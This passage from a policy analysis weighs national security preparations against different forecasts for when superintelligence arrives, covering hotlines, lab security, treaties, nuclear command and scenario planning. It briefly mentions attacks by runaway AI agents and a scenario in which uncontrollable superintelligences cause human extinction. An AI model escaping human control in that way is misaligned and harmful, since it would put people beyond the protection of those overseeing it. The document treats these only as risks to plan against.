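Measures that reduce both risks deserve priority because they are useful even while forecasters disagree about the date. A secure line between Washington and Beijing could help the two governments explain a false missile alarm or an attack by runaway AI agents. Money for an AI emergency should not come from the budget for preventing accidental nuclear war, particularly if superintelligence is decades away.

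### Matching measures to lead times

A measure can protect a country from superintelligence only if it is ready before superintelligence arrives. The table below gives the chance that a measure begun today will be ready too late, assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival. The lead times are planning assumptions, and real projects could take much more or less time.

| Measure | Assumed lead time | 3-year median | 14-year median | 24-year median |
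|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | 6 months | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Better security at AI laboratories | 2 years | 37% | 9% | 6% |
| Treaty with inspections | 5 years | 69% | 22% | 13% |
| Hardened nuclear command systems | 7 years | 80% | 29% | 18% |
| New class of submarine | 15 years | 97% | 52% | 35% |

The hotline is worth having no matter when superintelligence arrives. It costs little, and American and Chinese officials can finish the incident channel they agreed on in September without settling any dispute about dates.

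Laboratory security is nearly as easy to justify, because it protects models that thieves might steal today and makes sabotage harder. On the shortest timeline, companies should start with the quickest improvements, such as limiting which staff can copy a model, because a two-year programme has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing too late. But if stronger security prevents rival governments from seeing what a company is doing, they may assume the worst, so security works best alongside some agreed way of reassuring them.

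If the median arrival date is three years away, a full treaty would probably come too late, but negotiators could first seek a narrower agreement, such as one on advance notice of the largest training runs. If the median is fourteen years away, a treaty begun now has a 78% chance of being ready in time, which is a strong reason to start before anyone agrees on the date.

Work on command systems is worthwhile on all three timelines because hackers using current AI already threaten these systems. The overhaul would probably finish too late on the shortest timeline, but governments can introduce some protections much sooner. They could, for example, keep a non-digital way of sending orders or require officers to check any AI warning against a separate sensor. Research on AI in nuclear command is at an early stage. A committee at the Institute for Security and Technology that includes representatives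 of the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, plans to spend this year confirming the research priorities.

A new submarine is a poor response to a three-year forecast. If the median forecast is 14 years, the submarine has slightly less than an even chance of being ready before superintelligence arrives. If the median is 24 years, the chance is about 65%. But a navy also needs submarines for a world without superintelligence. If it cancelled replacements because of a short forecast that proved wrong, it could have only old boats during decades of ordinary nuclear rivalry.

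Building in stages would reduce the cost of a mistake in either direction. Suppose design work takes the first four years of a submarine programme and a tenth of its cost. By the end of 2030 the navy would know whether the shortest forecasts had come true, and nine-tenths of the money would still be unspent. The navy could also leave room in the hull for decoys and for equipment not yet invented. That room would help a fleet that might serve for forty years against unpredictable sensors, though it would add to the cost of every boat.

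### Governments and institutes that plan with scenarios

Canada has begun to prepare for a range of outcomes. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five scenarios for 2030:

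| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI short of AGI | Economic upheaval, and people gradually losing influence | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast wars | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
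| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

Their main recommendation is that governments prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years, and they warn that it might take only one or two. They also advise governments to decide where to limit the use of AI, such as in nuclear launch.

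Officials can use the scenarios to find a measure that fails badly in one future, but not to decide how much to spend on it, because the scenarios have no probabilities. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so a planner could not use them to test plans for a submarine that enters service in the 2040s, or to compare the arrival of superintelligence in 2031 with its arrival in 2045.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, designed the scenarios in *The future of AI* for the same kind of testing. The five scenarios, each with two endings, vary in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In the "Plateau" scenario, progress slows and investors lose interest by early 2027. One ending is a calm period in which AI is useful but limited. In the other, a company makes a breakthrough in mid-2027 that policymakers dismiss as an isolated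 success, and within a year hackers are using a freely available model to attack companies and local governments.

A planner can learn from that second ending even though the real AI industry did not slow down in 2026 as the scenario supposed. A government that cancels its precautions after a quiet year could be unprepared when progress resumes. But neither set of scenarios shows which future is likely, and a vivid story can make an unlikely future seem more probable than it is.

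RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises let officials practise making decisions in an AI crisis. Participants simulate a meeting of the US president's senior national security advisers and have to recommend a response. Such an exercise takes little time to organise and doesn't depend on knowing when superintelligence will arrive. It can also expose practical gaps, such as two departments that each expect the other to act.

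The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for several possible dates. A law enacted on 18 December 2025 required it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must study how AI could develop towards AGI "across multiple time horizons" and what America's adversaries might do with it. It must also write a strategy for adopting advanced AI that preserves appropriate human decision-making and lets people override it.

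The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Unlike outside institutes, these officials can change budgets. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI count the committee among the law's most notable AI provisions. But the law requires it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before it reports. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether the committee has met.

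Such work can lapse. Another Pentagon body, the Responsible AI Working Council, which helps different parts of the department use AI safely, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities. The office that runs the council had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report from the US government's auditors, recommends that the Pentagon address the staffing problem and define how often the council should meet. The steering committee is at least legally required to keep meeting, but its members have many other demands on their time.

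Elsewhere in the government, the new US Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The force also ordered work on reporting AI incidents, which the channel with China will need.

The steering committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027 unless Congress extends it. If the median arrival time for superintelligence is fourteen years away and the yearly chance is constant, there is about a 95% chance that the committee will close before superintelligence arrives. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the Pentagon's AI office a duty to prepare for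 AGI, with no end date. That would suit a long timeline better, because the officials who wrote the first plan will probably have left long before anyone needs it.
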